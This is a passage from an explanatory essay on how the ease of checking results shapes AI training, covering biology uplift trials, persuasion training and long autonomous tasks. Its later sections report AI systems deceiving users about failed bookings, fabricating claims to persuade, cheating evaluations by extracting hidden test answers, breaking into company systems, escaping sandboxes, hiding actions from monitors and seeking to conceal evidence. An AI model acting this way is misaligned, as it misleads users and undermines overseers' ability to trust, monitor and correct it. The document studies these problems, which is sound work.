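The trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

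They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though the model put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

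The AI group appeared to make more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

The novices' failure doesn't necessarily show that text can't teach practical skill. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, which found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models gave better answers. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

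Wrong advice about materials is a failure of knowledge, so an expert can write down the right answer once and a developer can train a model to match it without running an experiment. Part of what held novices back in 2025 was therefore probably a fault that AI training removes quickly. Only another trial could show how much novices would gain from better advice.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But 71 of its 76 members didn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and hadn't asked anyone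 to combine the tasks into one project.

### Stored results and simulated cells

A developer can sometimes check a model's prediction about biology against the recorded result of a past experiment instead of running a new one. Laboratories have already run a huge number of experiments. The slow laboratory work only has to be done once, and a model can then practise on the result as often as the developer likes.

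Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test from real data on drug effects, gene screens and human genetics. Models had to judge how likely a hypothesis was, given the evidence. At first, the models' forecasts were about as accurate as always giving the average rate at which hypotheses were true. Training against the recorded outcomes made the models better at telling true hypotheses from false ones and at stating suitable confidence.

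Companies use stored results in their own tests too. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a test of whether models can tell how changes to real laboratory procedures affected the outcome. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life-science work, scored 63.2%, and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Anthropic (2026) gives its models laboratory results for one set of proteins and asks them to rank another set from the same project. Mythos 5.1 scored 49.3%, only slightly above its predecessor's 48.2%. Stored results are limited to what somebody has already tried.

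Simulators can score new ideas. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes "soft" verification, in which a computer model of a cell predicts an experiment's outcome and the prediction replaces the laboratory result. The system rbio1, cited in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), trains a language model this way. This makes checks fast and repeatable, but the reward is only as reliable as the simulator.

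Models can get biological mechanisms wrong even with unlimited simulated experiments. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025), models had to work out the mechanism behind a simulated biological system by experimenting on it. They did worse as the systems became more complex, and often proposed mechanisms that fitted the data they had collected but failed under new starting conditions.

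A simulator is probably safer as a filter than as a reward. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate enzymes for washing powder, and 10 of them work. A simulator passes 9 of those 10, along with 2% of the 990 that don't work, or about 20. The laboratory then tests about 29 candidates instead of 1,000 and rejects the 20 or so that don't work. If the simulator set the reward in training, about 69% of the rewarded candidates wouldn't work, and the model could learn to produce any flaw that the simulator consistently missed.

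Anthropic plans to drop one automated safety test of weapons-relevant design because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work in biology. The automatic grader could pass designs that would fail and reject some that might succeed. Checkers for written procedures have similar limits. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a model that checks laboratory procedures step by step, and warns that the model's scores don't replace expert review.

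### Automated laboratories

Another approach is to use robots to make real experiments cheaper and more frequent. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, a program rejected any that the robots couldn't physically make, and the robots ran the rest and sent back the measurements. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the final mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result and raised the yield by 27%. Once GPT-5 had a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to set the record.

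People still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, and the project covered only one protein. Access to papers may also have helped a good deal, since OpenAI says many of GPT-5's proposals beat the earlier record as soon as it could search for papers.

The Red Queen Bio project gives another reason to be careful about crediting feedback. GPT-5's changes made the whole procedure 79 times as efficient. But one step improved 2.6-fold over five rounds of feedback, while the other improved 36-fold after a single round of 13 suggestions. Most of the gain therefore came from a good first guess, though the step that improved more may have had more room for improvement.

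OpenAI says that in both projects GPT-5 read the results and proposed the next experiments, but it doesn't report using the results to train the model. This kind of search for a better procedure can succeed in six rounds, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs hundreds. An automated laboratory can therefore speed up a particular project long before it is fast enough to check a model's answers during training. Its records may still become training data later.

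Researchers disagree about how well models use experimental feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that every model it tested chose worse experiments when researchers hid the results of earlier ones, which contradicts a previous finding that models largely ignored such results. Feedback may help only a little when results are scarce. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared methods on 36 sets of laboratory measurements. In one comparison, the full AI-guided method scored slightly below a version with no AI edits on one measure (0.590 against 0.603) and slightly above it on another (0.391 against 0.349).

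### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new ones. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier wording of CB-2 referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the change makes earlier and later judgments harder to compare.

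Throughout the second half of 2026, Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the copy of its report in *Claude Fable 5*, it said in June that the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than before, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5 in July, for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and for the small model Haiku 5.5 in October.

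Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold, but it treats them as if they do as a precaution. For CB-2, it relied heavily on experts who worked through scenarios with Mythos 5.1. The biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They criticised its lack of new ideas, its strategic judgment and its overconfidence, and noted errors that only an expert would catch.

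The pattern fits the theory fairly well. Models already beat experts on questions with an answer key, while the weaknesses that keep them below CB-2 are in skills that are hard to score. But models may struggle with original ideas for other reasons, and the judgment that they fall below CB-2 is itself hard to verify. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemistry, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

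### Delay, or an advantage for people with laboratories?

Greenblatt distinguishes between checks in training and checks during use. Slow experiments make it hard for a developer to train any model on practical laboratory work, but a user with a laboratory can test a model's advice, discard what fails and ask again. A novice given the same advice often can't tell a sound suggestion from a plausible mistake.

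An Anthropic exercise suggests how much trained users can gain from AI. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell general biologists' plans from plant-disease specialists' plans, and the strongest general team outscored one of the specialist teams. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had only five teams and didn't test whether the plans would work.

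So slow testing partly shifts the danger to people who already have laboratories. That still helps, because there are far fewer of them. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, people who want to cause mass harm rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. The shift is less reassuring if the main worry is a government programme or a well-funded group, which may have both the expertise and the resources.

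Even a well-equipped group has to wait for its experiments. A project that needs 20 rounds of two weeks each takes 40 weeks. Better advice might halve the number of rounds, but the project would still take 20 weeks. A computer break-in can finish in an afternoon, as the Zero Energy runs did. Biology therefore seems likely to leave defenders more time to respond than hacking does, unless models become good enough to get most things right at the first attempt.

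For novices, the delay may be shorter than the 2025 trial suggests, because some of their difficulty came from bad advice, and advice is improving. Automated laboratories could also eventually take over some of the practical work. But a company that runs one can inspect and refuse any order, a check that society doesn't have on a model running on a criminal's own computer.

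## Why is persuasion cheap to train?

Persuasion has no answer key for which argument is best, but a short survey can show within minutes whether a listener changed their mind. A laboratory result, by contrast, is a fact but can take weeks to obtain. Persuasion is therefore a good test of how much objective truth matters in training, compared with speed and volume.

How easily persuasion can be measured depends on what counts as success. A developer can check whether a listener gave 40 pence to a charity, even if people disagree about whether the charity deserves it. If the developer only wants to raise money, the donation is the goal itself. It becomes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, when the developer also wants the listener to be well informed or still happy with the decision a year later.

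### Turning reactions into rewards

| Trace | How it becomes a reward | Properties it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A model learns to predict which replies get a thumbs-up or a heart | Fast, scalable | Most replies get no rating |
| Clicks | A program counts clicks on competing versions | Fast, scalable | A click shows interest, not agreement |
| Time spent | A program records minutes of use or return visits | Scalable, continuous | Hard to trace to any one reply |
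| Donations | The reward rises with the amount | Fast, continuous | Someone has to put up real money |
| Opinion surveys | The reward is the change in stated agreement | Fast, continuous | Participants need paying |

None of these traces shows that the persuader was right. They are also noisy for any one person, who might click by accident or donate because it's payday. But developers can make up for random noise by collecting data from many people.

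*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that its chatbot's users can attach to replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. If GRPO used the hearts directly, about 98% of groups of 16 replies would contain none, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Meta instead trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict the chance of a heart, so every new reply got a graded score.

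They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with each version answering at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. A million replies would normally earn about 1,000 hearts, so the increase is about 280, nearly six times the typical chance variation. With 10,000 replies, the increase would have been about three hearts, far too few to notice.

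One round of this training took 256 specialised chips one to two days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $18,000 to $37,000. The main problem was reward hacking. When training rewarded hearts too strongly, the model began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model.

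Advertising is an obvious use for such methods. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that writes ads, with a reward model and live tests.

A person can hear a pitch for the first time only once, so some researchers use simulated listeners, which they can restart. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward after each turn was the change in the simulated listener's belief. This is more informative than a single score for the whole conversation because it shows which message worked. The trained model also succeeded with listener models that weren't used in training, but these were simulations too.

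*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) instead used predicted donations as a reward. Its predictions of how much people would give had some value, but its predictions of whether they would agree to give weren't reliably better than guessing the average.

### Training compared with model size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

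The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. This selection increased the average persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points. Finetuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

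Among models with the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in computing power for pretraining added about 1.8 points. The reward model therefore added nearly as much as a twentyfold increase would. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Personalization, which gave the model information about the listener, added only about 0.4 points.

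The data was fairly cheap by the standards of AI companies. If participants earned £12 an hour, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. Thousands of participants can also have these conversations at the same time.

But the reward model added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' own models. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the later version's training, but outsiders don't know how, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI rewarded persuasion.

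Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under it, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

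The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may instead be a side effect of producing so many claims. The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so it did not penalize a persuasive claim for being false.

### Debaters, canvassers and real money

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

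Coaching the debaters didn't close their gap with the AI. Forty-three of them came back, practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

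The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

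In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group. People who had talked with professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

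These results show how persuasive AI has become, but they don't show that persuasion rewards made it so. The researchers used general-purpose models with written instructions and gave them no extra training in persuasion. Pretraining and general finetuning could have taught the models to write quickly and recall many relevant claims. As with software exploits, much of the skill may have transferred from other training. The 2025 experiments are better evidence for the effect of easy measurement, because the researchers compared results with and without an added reward model.

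### Training for approval

Some of the same methods can teach a model to please people in harmful ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

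In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hide the problem. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. The researchers had given the simulated users these weaknesses, so we can't tell from the experiments how common such behaviour would be with real people.

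A milder problem appeared with real people in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

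Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted a trial with a small number of users, which had gone well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The users' approval was real, so more of the same data would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

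Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and trained each on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. After training, one model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a reported increase of 188.6%. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. Most of the other harms they measured increased, usually by a much smaller percentage.

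The study also gives some reason to trust simulated audiences. In one sales test, the simulation implied that the trained model would win about 56% of comparisons with the original model. Real people then preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This was only one task and one model, but if simulations often match human preferences this closely, developers could train persuasive models with very few human participants.

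More recent work shows how quickly a simulated listener can reward dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Another language model played the juror and reported how strongly it believed the defendant should be convicted. The reward was the change in that belief from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

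The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's belief, which started at 10%, by 49 points before training and 86 points after. Training took 100 steps of GRPO, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. But each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check the prosecutor's claims against it. A political argument has no such list, so penalizing false claims would require a checker that uses far more resources.

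A skill can therefore advance quickly even without an objective truth to check it against, if developers can measure its effect on people at scale. This partly supports premise 3, because manipulation is one of the dangerous abilities in AI safety policies, and it is much easier to train than we would expect if we considered only whether its outputs can be checked for truth. Developers could train helpful skills the same way if people can judge the results quickly, as mediators' clients perhaps can. But listeners react at once and may not discover that they were misled until months later, if ever, so measuring immediate reactions rewards influence more reliably than good advice.

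### Fading effects and other limits

Most of the persuasion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The effect on opinions lasted somewhat better in the 2025 experiments, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

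A reward based on opinions measured right after the conversation would therefore have overstated the ten-month effect nearly sevenfold. Training on the later opinions would allow only about one round a year, which makes lasting persuasion much harder to train than immediate persuasion. But many uses need only immediate persuasion, because a fundraiser or a fraudster can collect the money right away.

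The survey setting probably also makes AI look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. Participants had chosen to take part and were paid to read long messages from a stranger, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote. People the listener already knows and trusts might also do better against AI than strangers did.

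Developers can also choose to reward approval less heavily. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged flattery before the April 2025 update, but none of the company's launch tests measured it. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when users seem to like the model. These policies don't bind a political campaign that trains its own open model, and the 2025 experiments suggest that a small model would be enough.

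Withholding data may slow such a campaign. AISI, which supported the 2026 experiments, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could help others train persuasive models. This restriction does little to hinder a company with a popular chatbot, which can collect its own users' reactions every day.

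## Can long autonomous tasks be checked well enough to train on?

Longer tasks give a model fewer results to train on in the same amount of time, even when checking each result is quick. A model that tries to change someone's mind can get a score after a ten-minute conversation. An agent that moves a company's billing records to new software may work for ten hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, even if the final test takes a second. In ten hours, one machine can get 60 results from ten-minute attempts, but only one from a ten-hour attempt.

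Extra machines allow more attempts at once, but they can't shorten an attempt. R1-Zero's roughly 650 training rounds would take about nine months if each lasted ten hours, compared with four and a half days if each lasted ten minutes.

Long attempts also fail more often. At 90% reliability per step, the success rate falls from about 12% over 20 steps to about 0.5% over 50. With groups of 8 attempts, every attempt would fail in about 35% of groups on the 20-step task and 96% on the 50-step task, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

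### How much can one verdict teach?

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of attempts pass, the average verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.53 bits when 12% pass and 0.08 bits when 1% pass. Imitation can teach more. If a model would give the right answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer conveys about 6.6 bits.

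The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model can learn at most 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, it writes a long chain of tokens before it gets one verdict. Ord assumed chains of at least 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of the time, and about a million for software tasks that take people an hour and a half.

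Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Feedback on whether it succeeded nearly always helps a model, but the exact wording of a hasty website comment helps it little.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative reply to Ord and to a similar argument by Dwarkesh Patel, builds on the second point. Models often improve a lot within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and sometimes within ten. The essay's explanation is that pretraining provides a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while every verdict is about the task itself. As evidence, it says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.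 This is a good comparison because the attempts are the same, but the essay gives no figures.

R1-Zero's results also suggest that the number of bits in the training signal is a poor predictor of progress. Its AIME score rose about fivefold in training, though its 5.3 million verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

But the reply agrees with Patel that a model needs a reasonable success rate first, since a few bits of information, however relevant, can't teach it a language from scratch. The shortage of information therefore matters most for long tasks that models almost never complete.

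Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that developers need about 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more when the model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

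Models have so far kept improving at long tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. One likely reason is that models don't have to learn long tasks entirely from long attempts. Practice on short tasks can make each step more reliable, and those gains compound over a long task.

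### Checking the final state or the milestones

A developer can check a long task with little effort by looking only at the final state. In the billing example, a program can compare every record in the new software with the old one. Nobody has to read ten hours of logs, and the model can take any route to the result. But this check gives only one result for the whole task, and it misses anything the program doesn't inspect, so a model that switched off the company's backups to save time would still pass.

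Scoring milestones gives more information. Suppose the developer divides the move into ten stages that the model must complete in order, such as exporting the customer list and matching every invoice. The score can then take 11 values and carry up to about 3.5 bits. Many groups in which no attempt finished also become useful for training, because some attempts got further than others. Finer scoring could raise that maximum much more, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

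Someone has to write milestones for every task, and those milestones favour the route the writer had in mind. They can also reward the wrong strategy. If each of the ten milestones earns one point and finishing earns no bonus, a cautious model that always stops after eight averages 8 points. A model that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise reaches none averages 7, although only that model ever completes the task.

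The best type of reward may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes experiments in which smaller models benefited from rewards that came in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler but frequent rewards.

### Deciding which steps deserve credit

Suppose an agent deletes a table of invoices in its second hour, notices in its fifth, restores the table and finishes the job. GRPO reinforces the deletion as strongly as the restoration. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a related fault in GRPO, which compares each result with the average for the whole task even though the chance of success changes as the agent works.

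If we knew the chance of success before and after each step, we could assign credit much better. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive a simple ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{step} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{step})} = \frac{P(\text{success after the step})}{P(\text{success before the step})}$$

The left side divides how often the agent takes this step in successful attempts by how often it takes it in all attempts, starting from the same situation. If deleting the table cuts the chance of success from 40% to 5%, the ratio is one-eighth. If restoring it brings the chance back to 40%, the ratio is 8, so the rescue deserves much more credit than the mistake.

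Those chances are hard to estimate. Developers can train a second model, called a critic, to estimate them, but *GraphHCA* notes that this takes a lot of compute for large language models and is particularly hard when successes are rare. Developers can also count how often earlier attempts succeeded from the same situation. That works in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, because many attempts pass through the same room, but two ten-hour software projects will rarely reach exactly the same state.

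Other methods require less work from the developer. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent that summarises its earlier work also cites the turns it considers critical. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts and gives the important ones more weight. The method outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with credit for each step, which is noisier. This adds almost no computation, but the tests used only small models, in ALFWorld and a simulated shop.

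*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) notes that methods of this kind mainly redistribute a reward that comes from outside the model. Distributing the reward more precisely does not correct a wrong final verdict. These methods may also fail on much longer tasks. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers had tested them only on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, and assigning credit when the reward is uncertain was still largely unsolved.

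A developer can instead train a judge model to score each step as progress or a mistake. The scores add new information, but the agent may learn to write steps that only look like progress. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training to avoid this kind of reward hacking.

### Starting near the end

A model can also learn a long task backwards. The developer saves a nearly finished state, lets the model practise the last few steps, and moves the starting point earlier as the model improves. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) applies this idea, already used in robot control, to language-model agents. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about half its attempts when it starts six or seven steps from the end. A pass-or-fail verdict is most informative at that success rate, and the attempts are also short.

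This requires a supply of half-finished work, usually from a successful attempt or a human demonstration. The model also starts from somebody else's good early decisions, so it practises finishing a plan long before it practises making one. In a large software project, choosing the overall design may be the hardest part.

Training on separate short tasks avoids the need for saved states, but Ord warns that a model learns little from tasks it already does well. Yet long tasks need near-perfect reliability on each step. Developers can also train the model to imitate examples of agents doing tasks before reinforcement learning begins. This raises the success rate without waiting for lucky attempts, but somebody has to produce the examples.

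### More time to find a shortcut

Longer attempts give a model more chances to fool the checker. If a model has a 2% chance per hour of finding a loophole, it would find one in about 0.3% of ten-minute attempts and 18% of ten-hour attempts. If honest work succeeds in half of the short attempts and 12% of the long ones, loopholes account for under 1% of passes on the short task and well over half on the long one. Training on the long task would mostly reinforce cheating, even though the checker is equally sound on both.

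METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

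| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmarks, METR didn't think Sol was far ahead of its rivals. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

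METR explains in its notes on time horizons that it uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then check. That is practical for about 1,000 runs, but training with millions of long attempts has to rely almost entirely on automatic checks, and any cheating they miss is rewarded.

### Persistence and loss of control

Training on long tasks rewards abilities that would make an AI system harder to stop. To finish a long task, an agent has to keep working when its first plan fails, use unfamiliar tools and recover from its own mistakes. A good check of the final result rewards all of this, so no one has to grade persistence separately.

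A developer could easily score whether an agent gets out of a restricted environment, but nobody is likely to train a model to evade human authority for months while real people try to find and correct it. Such an exercise would take far too long to repeat thousands of times, and people who had caught one attempt would look for the same trick in the next. Any skill at lasting evasion would therefore have to come mostly by transfer from other training.

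Those who worry think the transfer could be substantial, because escaping a test environment, hiding evidence and misleading a checker are all useful for evasion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation scored them. Ajeya Cotra called the incident a major warning shot in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR also reports that OpenAI's incidents with Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

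Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the models want to escape control. A commenter on Cotra's post offers the simpler explanation that the system is trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help. Ord's view of reinforcement learning also gives some reason to expect limited transfer. He thinks it produces deep skill in the areas developers train on but much less breadth than pretraining, and he recalls that training an earlier DeepMind system on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another.

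A system also has to keep evading detection. With a 95% chance of escaping notice each day, it would have only about a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. Many copies could try, but catching one would alert the people looking for the others.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI noticed these faults, it would probably also notice more dangerous ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If developers have trained a model against a monitor and the monitor then reports good behaviour, the model may be behaving well or may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This is partly why OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning.

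The evidence so far better fits the sceptics' account of why agents cheat, since in most known cases they did it to complete a task or raise a score. This is only partly comforting, because an agent that breaks into a company's systems for a better score does much the same damage as one that breaks in to escape, and training can accidentally reward break-ins that raise the score.

### Training pauses

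Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian news report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, also links the decision to agents that overstepped their instructions on US government websites, and says OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

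During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the two groups hadn't verified the fix.

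Blocking internet access during training removes one way for an agent to escape or cheat. Training on some long tasks may also become harder, since an agent that will later work on live websites has to practise on copies.

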